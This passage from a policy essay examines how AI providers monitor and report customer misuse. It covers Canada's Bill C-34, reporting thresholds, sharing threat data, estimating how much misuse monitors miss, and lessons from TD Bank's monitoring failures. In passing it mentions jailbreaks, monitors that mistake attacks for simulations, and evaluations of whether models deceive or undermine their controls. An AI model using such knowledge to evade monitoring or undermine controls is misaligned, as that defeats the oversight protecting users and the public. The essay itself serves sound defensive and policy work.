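On 10 June 2026, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which people often describe as a response to Tumbler Ridge. Under the bill, a new Digital Safety Commission would publish guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP, but the bill doesn't require chatbot companies to report violent users (House of Commons of Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026).

The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's because the danger doesn't have to be imminent and a company only needs to suspect a risk. The June 2025 conversations might well have counted as reportable under such guidelines, but this can't be checked because the conversations are secret and the guidelines don't exist yet.

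Companies would also have to give the commission their criteria for contacting the police, if they have any, along with the number of notifications, the agencies they notified and the circumstances. They would publish most of this, but not the circumstances. That would be more informative than OpenAI's "over 200", but the bill doesn't expressly require companies to disclose how many cases they considered and decided not to report to the police, which would have included the Tumbler Ridge account.

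The bill requires a chatbot to interrupt the conversation if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. Companies don't have to search conversations for harmful content under the bill.

Many agents probably fall outside the bill. It defines a chatbot service as one that is available to the public, converses in a human-like way and could simulate a lasting relationship with the user. ChatGPT plausibly fits, but an agent that a company runs on its own servers to test software probably doesn't. The provisions on notifying police also cover only death and serious injury, so they wouldn't normally apply to an agent that steals data or money.

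By 5 December 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The governing Liberals have a majority, so the minister will largely decide which amendments pass. Most of the argument has been about the definition of hate speech and a ban on social media accounts for under-16s.

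The commission would also take time to set up. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes a Conservative MP who said the government expects this to take 12 to 18 months or more. Even if the bill passes in early 2027, the guidelines may not appear before 2028.

### Should reporting be a legal duty?

Supporters of a legal duty to report don't trust companies to judge cases that could embarrass them. Bond quotes Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, as saying that the only people looking at safety systems are those who make money from them. A legal duty would apply to every provider, including those that currently report nothing. It could also come with protection from lawsuits, as banks' reporting duty does, so that companies wouldn't stay silent for fear of being sued by the user.

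Diab, a law professor in British Columbia, opposes a duty to report because AI companies lack the context to recognise a real threat. People write crime novels with chatbots, act out video games and vent about their lives. Professionals who assess threats also consider someone's psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons, most of which a chatbot company can't see. Diab expects that companies would protect themselves by reporting doubtful cases, and that people would stop confiding in chatbots.

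Diab also points out that the police already knew the Tumbler Ridge attacker. They had visited her home several times over her mental health and had seized guns from the household, though the legal owner later got them back. This history makes it less certain that a call from OpenAI would have prevented the attack, which British Columbia's lawsuit alleges was possible. But it is also a reason to make the call, because OpenAI didn't know about the guns and the police presumably didn't know about the conversations. An officer who knew about both would have had more reason to act than either OpenAI or the police had alone.

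Diab's argument about context is therefore a better reason for companies not to judge cases alone than for them not to report cases at all. One compromise is for companies to send reports to an independent body of threat assessors, much as Canadian banks report to a financial intelligence agency that decides what to pass on. Diab accepts that this could reduce over-reporting, but objects that companies would still have to scan private conversations.

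Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, makes a similar objection in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI Chatbots*. An earlier Canadian bill deliberately exempted private messages and didn't require companies to search for harmful content. Geist thinks chatbot conversations are more like private messages or web searches than social media posts, and would prefer a law that makes companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

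OpenAI already scans conversations, so a duty to report what it finds wouldn't create that intrusion, but it could make it worse, because a company facing penalties would scan more widely and keep more data. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* makes a similar argument about incentives even for C-34, under which penalties can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue.

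A narrow duty to report seems defensible. A company would have to report a threat once its own trained reviewers had judged it credible and serious, and the law would penalise the company for ignoring that judgment but not for failing to detect a threat. In Takáts's model, the fine would then apply only when *p* is already high, so it wouldn't encourage weak reports. Managers might discourage reviewers from writing down such a judgment, so an outside auditor would need to read a sample of the cases the company dismissed.

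### Different thresholds for different harms

OpenAI's test of an imminent and credible risk is designed for violence. It works poorly for some other harms, because the consequences of waiting and of making a mistaken report are different. The table shows how a provider might treat each kind of harm.

| Harm | Enough evidence to tell someone | Whom to tell first | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | Trained reviewers think the person may act soon, even if the target or date is unclear | Police where the person or target is | Immediately |
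| Fraud in progress | Someone seems about to pay a scammer or has just paid | The bank or payment company, then the police | Within hours |
| Intrusion into a network | The agent is inside a system, or is using stolen passwords, with no sign of permission | The system's owner | Immediately |
| Work towards a weapon of mass destruction | Credible signs of intent, even if an attack is months away | A national agency with the right expertise | Within a day |
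| A finished crime with no further danger | A full investigation supports the finding | Police, if a referral is justified | After the investigation |

It makes sense for a provider to warn a system's owner about a possible intrusion on weaker evidence than it would need before naming a customer to the police. A mistaken warning usually takes the owner an hour to check, whereas a mistaken report of violence can bring armed officers to the home of a novelist or of someone in a mental health crisis.

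In fraud cases, it is often better to contact the bank first because it can stop the payment. The FBI said that in 2024 its recovery team froze about two-thirds of the money in the cases it took up. Freezing the money depends on reaching the bank before the thief withdraws it. The $5,000 threshold for SARs would be a poor guide to when to report, because an agent could take $200 from each of 10,000 people and no single victim's loss would come near the threshold.

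A provider shouldn't wait until an attack is imminent to report someone trying to grow a dangerous virus, because the hardest work may be over by then. But lawful research can look very similar, as it did in Anthropic's biology cases, so the provider should look for evidence of intent and consider asking the researcher's institution before going to the police.

### Warning victims

Victims often don't know they have been attacked, as Anthropic found after its own models' break-ins. Anthropic said that when it uncovered the 2025 espionage campaign against about thirty targets, it notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

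A useful warning to a victim lists the machines and accounts the agent reached, when it reached them, what it took and what it left behind. The victim doesn't need the attacker's other conversations. The provider should find a contact independently, because the attacker may be reading the victim's email. The provider also shouldn't send stolen passwords back in an ordinary message.

Where the Stored Communications Act applies, a provider may give a private company account details and technical records. But the act's emergency exception for content covers only disclosures to the government, so it doesn't by itself let a provider send an attacker's prompts to the victim. The victim usually needs only a list of affected servers and times.

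One attacker can have too many victims for the provider to call individually. In a case like the suspected ShinyHunters affiliate's theft of login tokens, the cloud company that issued the tokens could cancel them all at once, and a national cybersecurity agency may have contacts at organisations the provider can't reach.

In scams such as the Cambodian network's, the provider may not know who the victims are, but a messaging company is much more likely to know their accounts. WhatsApp sent OpenAI the first tip in that case, and it makes sense for providers to share information with messaging companies too.

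### What companies can share with each other

A customer banned by one AI provider can open an account with another the same day. Companies can make this harder by sharing information, and the risk to innocent people depends on what they share.

The least risky information to share is the technical details of an attack, such as the addresses of malicious servers, digital fingerprints of malware, and prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was sharing technical indicators of distillation campaigns with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. Details that identify an account, such as an email address or payment card, are more useful for finding a returning offender but can also lead to a theft victim or a relative. A bare conclusion, such as "we banned this person for cybercrime", is the most dangerous to share because the company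 that receives it can't check whether it is true.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities. The agreement is better suited to sharing information about a new kind of jailbreak than about a user who talks about shooting people.

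Lantern, a programme the Tech Coalition started in 2023, comes closer to sharing warnings about individuals. Participating technology companies exchange signals about child sexual exploitation, such as usernames and email addresses. A signal isn't proof, and the company that receives it has to investigate under its own rules before acting.

#### The rule that lets banks share

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets American financial institutions share information about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism. It is voluntary and works as follows:

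1. Each institution registers with FinCEN and renews its registration every year.
2. Before sharing, it takes reasonable steps to check that the other institution has registered too.
3. It shares facts about the suspected activity, but not a SAR or the fact that one exists.
4. The recipient keeps the information secure. It may use it only for certain purposes, such as deciding whether to report the activity or whether to open or keep an account.
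5. If they follow the rules, both are protected from lawsuits over the sharing.

The banks may then file one SAR together, since the regulation on SARs lets them share the underlying facts to prepare it. Suppose a customer moves $4,000 through each of three banks to the same shell company. Each bank might see nothing worth reporting, but together they can see the $12,000 total.

An attacker could similarly split an attack across AI providers, using one model to write the login page, another to write the email and a third to write the code that stores the passwords. No provider could detect the whole plan from its own logs. A rule like section 314(b) would let providers share information once one of them had good reason to be suspicious, without giving each of them access to the others' traffic.

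AI providers have some legal protection when they share information about cyber threats. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies that share signs of an attack, provided they first remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. It also contains an antitrust exemption. But the act lapsed in October 2025, and Congress has revived it only for short periods, so it is an uncertain basis for a permanent system. Nor was it written to cover warnings about violent users.

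#### Antitrust limits

American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A list of malicious servers, for example, contains no information about prices or product plans. The antitrust risk is greater when rivals agree to refuse the same customer, because that can look like a boycott.

Distillation is an awkward case because the suspected offenders are also competitors. If several American providers exchanged evidence about a Chinese laboratory and then agreed to cut it off, they would be protecting their models from copying but also weakening a rival. They would be safer sharing the evidence and each deciding separately what to do. They should also keep records of those decisions and leave commercial details, such as how much the customer spends, out of what they share.

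#### The danger of a common blacklist

A shared list of banned customers would multiply the effect of each mistake. Suppose five providers each wrongly ban one honest customer in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent. An honest customer who uses all five has about a 0.5% chance of losing at least one account, but almost no chance of losing all of them. If every provider automatically copies the others' bans, the chance of losing all five rises to about 0.5%.

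If the main providers had shared a blacklist, Belo, the company that Anthropic mistakenly suspended, could also have lost access to the others, leaving its staff with no alternative while they waited.

British banks and other companies record suspected fraud in a shared database run by Cifas, a fraud-prevention body, where an entry can stay for up to six years. Cifas tells its members not to reject someone solely because of an entry, but people with one can still struggle to open an account. In the United States, ChexSystems collects reports on bank accounts closed for misuse, and the law on credit reports lets people see and dispute their files. AI customers would need at least the same rights before providers could fairly share bans.

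Under a better system, providers would share evidence with an expiry date, and the recipient would have to find misuse on its own service before banning anyone. An urgent threat could justify briefly pausing an account while the recipient checks. If the first provider reversed its ban, it would have to tell every company it had warned, and those companies would have to undo any action they took because of the warning.

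## Testing whether monitoring and enforcement work

Anthropic's bans rose about eightfold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but this doesn't show whether people did less harm with Claude. A provider can ban more accounts because misuse has grown, because its detectors have improved or because it has lowered its threshold for a ban. To find out whether its monitoring and enforcement work, it has to estimate how many offenders it misses and how much harm those it catches do before it stops them.

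### What a rise in bans can mean

Suppose people misused 1,000 accounts last year. The provider banned 400 of those accounts and 100 innocent customers' accounts by mistake, so it reported 500 bans. This year it reports 1,000 bans. The table gives three possible explanations for the increase, with invented numbers.

| What changed | Misused accounts | Caught | Missed | Innocent customers banned |
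|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse grew | 2,250 | 900 | 1,350 | 100 |
| Detection improved | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| The provider lowered its threshold | 1,000 | 450 | 550 | 550 |

The published total is the same in all three cases, but the number of missed offenders ranges from 100 to 1,350. Returning offenders also inflate the total. If a provider bans ten accounts that one spammer opened one after another, it can report ten bans while the spammer keeps sending spam.

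Alerts and police referrals are also hard to interpret because they depend on the provider's thresholds and criteria. Better detection can also change the kind of offender a provider catches, which may partly explain why the 832 accounts in Anthropic's cyber study became riskier over the year.

One way to tell a rise in misuse from an improvement in detection is to keep an old detector unchanged and run it on a random sample of traffic every month. If it starts finding more misuse, the increase can't be due to a better detector or a lower threshold. A decrease is harder to interpret, because offenders may have learned to evade that detector.

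### Measures of harm

These measures are more informative than counts, though each has a weakness.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the first harmful act to a restriction | Find the first harmful action in the log of each confirmed case | Leaves out offenders nobody has found |
| Harm completed before the restriction | Count the servers entered, passwords taken or people defrauded, and check with victims | Victims may not know, and offenders may exaggerate |
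| Return rate after bans | Follow a sample of banned offenders for 90 days, using their tools, targets and payment details | A careful returner looks like someone who has left |
| Share of cases that outsiders found first | Record who first raised each case | Falls if outsiders stop looking |
| Share of planted test accounts caught | Pay testers to misuse accounts without warning the monitoring team | Testers may not behave like real offenders |

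Tests should measure the time to a restriction from the first harmful act, not from the alert. If an attack starts on Monday, triggers an alert on Thursday and leads to a ban an hour later, the attacker had three days to act, but measuring from the alert would give only one hour.

The average time taken to stop an attack can also mislead, because it leaves out attacks the provider hasn't found. A provider that stops six attacks within a day and never finds four others will report an average of under a day. If its detection improves and it finds one of the four after a year, its average will get much worse. Providers should instead report the share of all known attacks that they stopped within an hour, a day and a week, and revise these figures when they discover old cases.

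Harm is harder to measure than time, because the provider may have only the offenders' own claims about it, as in the Cambodian scam case. The amount of AI-generated material is a poor measure of harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation in which some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more.

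Cases that outsiders find can also give a rough estimate of recall, the share of real misuse that a provider detects. If victims, police and other companies report 50 offenders, and the provider had already caught 30 of them, its recall is about 60%. This assumes the 50 are typical, but outsiders are more likely to notice a conspicuous scam than a quiet theft, so the true figure may well be lower.

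Planted accounts give a more direct estimate because the provider knows how many there are. If it catches 40 out of 50, its estimated recall is 80%, with a plausible range of about 67% to 89%. The testers should try slow and divided attacks as well as obvious ones, and some should try to return after a ban, which would show how many returning users the provider misses.

Testers can't legally attack strangers' servers, so they need realistic targets of their own. If the targets look artificial, a monitor may dismiss the activity as a simulation, as one of Anthropic's newer monitors would have done in the Mythos 5 incident. Someone senior should also know which accounts belong to testers, so nobody reports a tester to the police.

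### The random audit

Planted accounts show how well a provider catches the kinds of misuse that testers thought of. To look for other kinds, the provider can have people review a random sample of accounts that its system never flagged.

Suppose reviewers check 10,000 unflagged accounts and find no misuse. If the true share of misused accounts is *p*, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *p*)^10,000. It falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. That is the 95% upper bound, so among 10 million accounts, reviewers could have missed up to about 3,000 offenders.

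If misuse is rare, an audit that finds none is weak evidence that monitoring works. In the earlier example, people were misusing 1,000 of 10 million accounts. Even if the provider had caught none of them, an audit of 10,000 accounts would find only one on average, and would find none about 37% of the time.

A bigger sample lowers the bound, but slowly. To lower it to 300 missed offenders, reviewers would have to check 100,000 accounts and find no misuse. At 20 minutes each, that would take about 33,000 hours, or a year's work for 19 people. Reviewers can also miss misuse in the accounts they check. If they recognise only half of it, the bound from the smaller audit doubles to 6,000.

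The audit should therefore focus more on riskier accounts, such as new accounts that use the strongest cyber models or those linked to banned users. Suppose the two checks described earlier missed 290 offenders, and 80% of them are among 100,000 accounts that the provider can identify as riskier.

| Audit of 10,000 accounts | Missed offenders it would find, on average |
|---|---|
| All chosen at random | 0.3 |
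| 8,000 from the riskier group and 2,000 from the rest | 19 |

Reviewers read 8,000 of the 100,000 accounts in the riskier group, so each offender they find represents 12.5 accounts. Finding 19 would imply about 240 missed offenders in that group, with a range of roughly 140 to 370. That estimate is precise enough to show whether a new detector has helped.

The riskier group should include accounts that scored well below the alert threshold, and the provider needs to keep sampling ordinary accounts in case its idea of risk is wrong. If it checked 2,000 of the 9.9 million ordinary accounts and found no offenders, the upper bound for that group would still be nearly 15,000 offenders. An audit that concentrates on riskier accounts is much better at finding missed offenders, but worse at proving that there are few of them.

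Neither kind of audit can cover customers whose text the provider doesn't keep. The provider should publish the share of accounts and traffic that the audit left out, because a good result for the rest isn't evidence that monitoring and enforcement work for the excluded accounts.

### Making misuse more expensive

Bans can reduce harm even if every offender can eventually return, because each new account takes time and money. An offender who would have spent a month on an attack may give up if bans make it take three months.

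Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, try to put a number on this effect. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below some level. Theirs is for a hypothetical AI company worried about novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who might use its model to cause large-scale harm. It works as follows:

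1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. The company pays testers, known as a red team, to get useful answers to them despite the safeguards. It records how long each tester takes.
3. The company doesn't actually ban these testers. It tells them when it would have done so and adds the time that a real offender would need to get a new account.
4. A second red team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts estimate the time for illegal methods, which testers can't use.
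5. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they will persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success does.

The expected harm in a year is then

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the damage from each success, *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards lower *p*(*t*) because some of the time goes on getting round them. The harm that the AI adds is the result with the AI minus the result without it.

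For example, suppose that 100 people make an attempt each year and that safeguards and bans triple the time needed for any given amount of progress. The chances of success below are invented.

| Longest time they will spend | People | No AI | AI without safeguards | AI with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 6 months | 10 | 2% | 10% | 3% |
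| Expected successes a year | | 0.35 | 3.1 | 0.6 |

Someone who spends three months working against the safeguards makes as much progress as they would in one month without them. The safeguards cut the number of successes that the AI adds from 2.75 a year to 0.25, although they don't keep anyone out permanently.

The model includes only time, but the cost of replacing accounts has a similar effect on people who misuse AI for profit. If a spam account earns $5 a day and costs $20 to replace, the spammer loses money only if the provider bans each account in less than four days. If identity checks raise the replacement cost to $100, the provider has 20 days. Faster detection and stricter identity checks can therefore partly substitute for each other.

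#### Weak assumptions

Clymer and colleagues say openly that some of the model's six assumptions are false, though they think a company can correct for this by choosing cautious numbers. Several fit AI agents badly:

- No attempt succeeds in under two weeks. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate's theft of login tokens took about 34 hours.
- The number of attempts is fixed and spread evenly over the year. In practice, news of a working jailbreak could attract many people at once.
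- Attempts are independent. Criminals share tools and stolen keys, so one success can make the next easier.
- The AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. An agent can also attack more victims at once, which increases the damage.
- Offenders make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. Real attackers split up and disguise their requests.
- Offenders need only a fixed number of requests a day. A group of agents can use thousands.

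The company in the example also allows itself a month to fix a serious weakness. This was fast enough in one simulation, where risk took three months to pass the acceptable level after someone released a jailbreak that worked on every request. A month is far too long against an agent that can steal data in hours. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks to future work and call their approach a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

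The model is useful for comparing safeguards even if its estimate of total harm is unreliable. For instance, a company could find that a ban delays an honest tester by two weeks but delays someone with a stolen key by only ten minutes. It would then know that stricter identity checks at sign-up won't deter that offender, and that it should work on detecting stolen keys.

### Displacement to other models

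A ban may also move the harm elsewhere. Banned offenders can switch to another provider, or they can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where there is no account to ban.

OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort apparently involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models, many of them Chinese, so this well-funded group was unlikely to depend on one company's chatbot.

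Some other tools that attackers need are also freely available. Anthropic points out that anyone can download software such as PentAGI, which organises AI agents to carry out the steps of a cyberattack.

These examples show that displacement happens, but not how often. Its importance depends on how many offenders move and how much harm they do afterwards. Suppose a provider bans 100 equally harmful offenders. If 40 give up and 60 move to a weaker model, where they do 70% as much harm, total harm falls by 58%. The provider's own records would show a fall of 100%. If 90 moved and did as much harm with the other model as before, total harm would fall by only 10%.

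Displacement is probably greatest for spam and simple scams, which don't need a very capable model. It should matter less for difficult attacks that only the strongest models can carry out, but this difference will shrink as open-weight models improve. Driving an offender to a private computer also means that no provider can warn the victims.

A provider can partly measure whether a ban worked by tracking the offenders' websites, malware and social media accounts afterwards. If a banned group's phishing sites keep appearing at the same rate, the ban has achieved little. Other AI companies may be able to say whether the group has moved to their services. For offenders who now use open-weight models, their websites, malware and social media accounts may be the only evidence available.

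### How monitoring failed at TD Bank

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to fail to maintain a proper anti-money-laundering programme. Its software left 92% of transaction volume unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* The unmonitored activity was worth about $18.3 trillion. The International Compliance Association's *The high price of negligence* puts the unmonitored share at 74% by value, so the percentage depends partly on how it is measured.

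The main gap was that the bank left whole categories of payment unmonitored, including most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that handles most American wages and bill payments. No change to an alert threshold could have caught a launderer who used only those payments.

The monitoring staff were nevertheless extremely busy. In 2018 the bank had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024). Anyone who judged the system by its alerts would have seen plenty of activity. TD Bank neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's findings beyond the facts in its guilty plea, but those findings include several failures that an AI provider could easily repeat:

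- The bank tested its rules mainly to reduce false positives. When staff found that some high-risk countries were missing from a rule, managers would approve only changes that didn't increase false alarms.
- In 2011 managers "paused" a rule for large cash deposits by businesses. It stayed off for at least ten years.
- The bank monitored payments through Zelle, an app for sending money, with a rule made for larger transfers. It required at least $10,000 in five business days, but Zelle's limit was $10,000 in 30 days.
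- When staff caught up with the alerts, they created a backlog of accounts to close. From 2018 to 2021, customers awaiting closure received over $5 billion.
- Accounts that collected cash in one place for withdrawal in another stayed open for an average of 329 days, even when the bank identified them.

The last two figures are better measures than alert counts because they show how much money moved and how long the accounts stayed open.

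Outsiders found some of the worst cases. The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD Bank admitted, describes a group of shell companies that moved nearly $120 million through the bank in 13 months. The bank filed no suspicious activity report on the companies until the police alerted it.

An audit is useful only if someone has to act on the result. In 2019 the bank also discovered 1.6 million customers whose risk it had never scored, and a small sample suggested that more than 200,000 of them might be high-risk. FinCEN says a committee of senior executives recommended against any work specific to this group, partly because it would compete with other projects.

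For an AI provider, the equivalent of the payment gap would be an agent product whose tool calls never reach the monitor. Before measuring recall, the provider should trace sample activity from every product to check that the monitor receives it, and repeat the check whenever it launches a new product.

### Independent testing

American law requires banks to have an independent audit function that tests their anti-money-laundering programmes, and regulators also examine the banks. TD Bank had both, and its regulators, internal auditors and outside consultants repeatedly warned it about its monitoring. But FinCEN found that when internal auditors tested the bank's assessment of its risks, they checked only whether controls existed, not whether staff used them properly.

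The bank agreed to pay $1.8 billion to the Department of Justice, and ABA Banking Journal (2024) reports that FinCEN's penalty was $1.3 billion. The settlements also require independent monitors for three and four years. FinCEN ordered an independent consultant to search past transactions for suspicious activity that the bank should have reported, which is similar to auditing unflagged accounts.

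AI providers have begun to accept outside checks, but mostly on how their models behave. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. That description is broad enough to include the monitoring of customers, but the assessors' own plans are narrower:

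- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

Neither plan covers how many misused accounts OpenAI misses or how many innocent customers it bans.

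The assessors' independence is also in dispute. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports that safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (Radar Digital, 2026), citing Reuters, says both companies sought control over what outside auditors could publish, and that OpenAI defended cuts as protecting confidential information. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay is reasonable if a report would reveal how to evade a monitor, but a company shouldn't be able to remove an embarrassing error rate.

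Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. They refer to model safety and technical controls, but not to misuse by customers.

These auditors could examine account monitoring if the companies added it to their contracts. They would need to choose their own sample of accounts, including dismissed alerts and bans that nobody appealed, and run test accounts without telling the monitoring team. To limit the loss of privacy, they could read customers' text on the provider's secure computers and publish only totals. A regulator can order a bank to fix the problems an audit finds, but an AI provider that volunteers for an audit can usually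 ignore the result.
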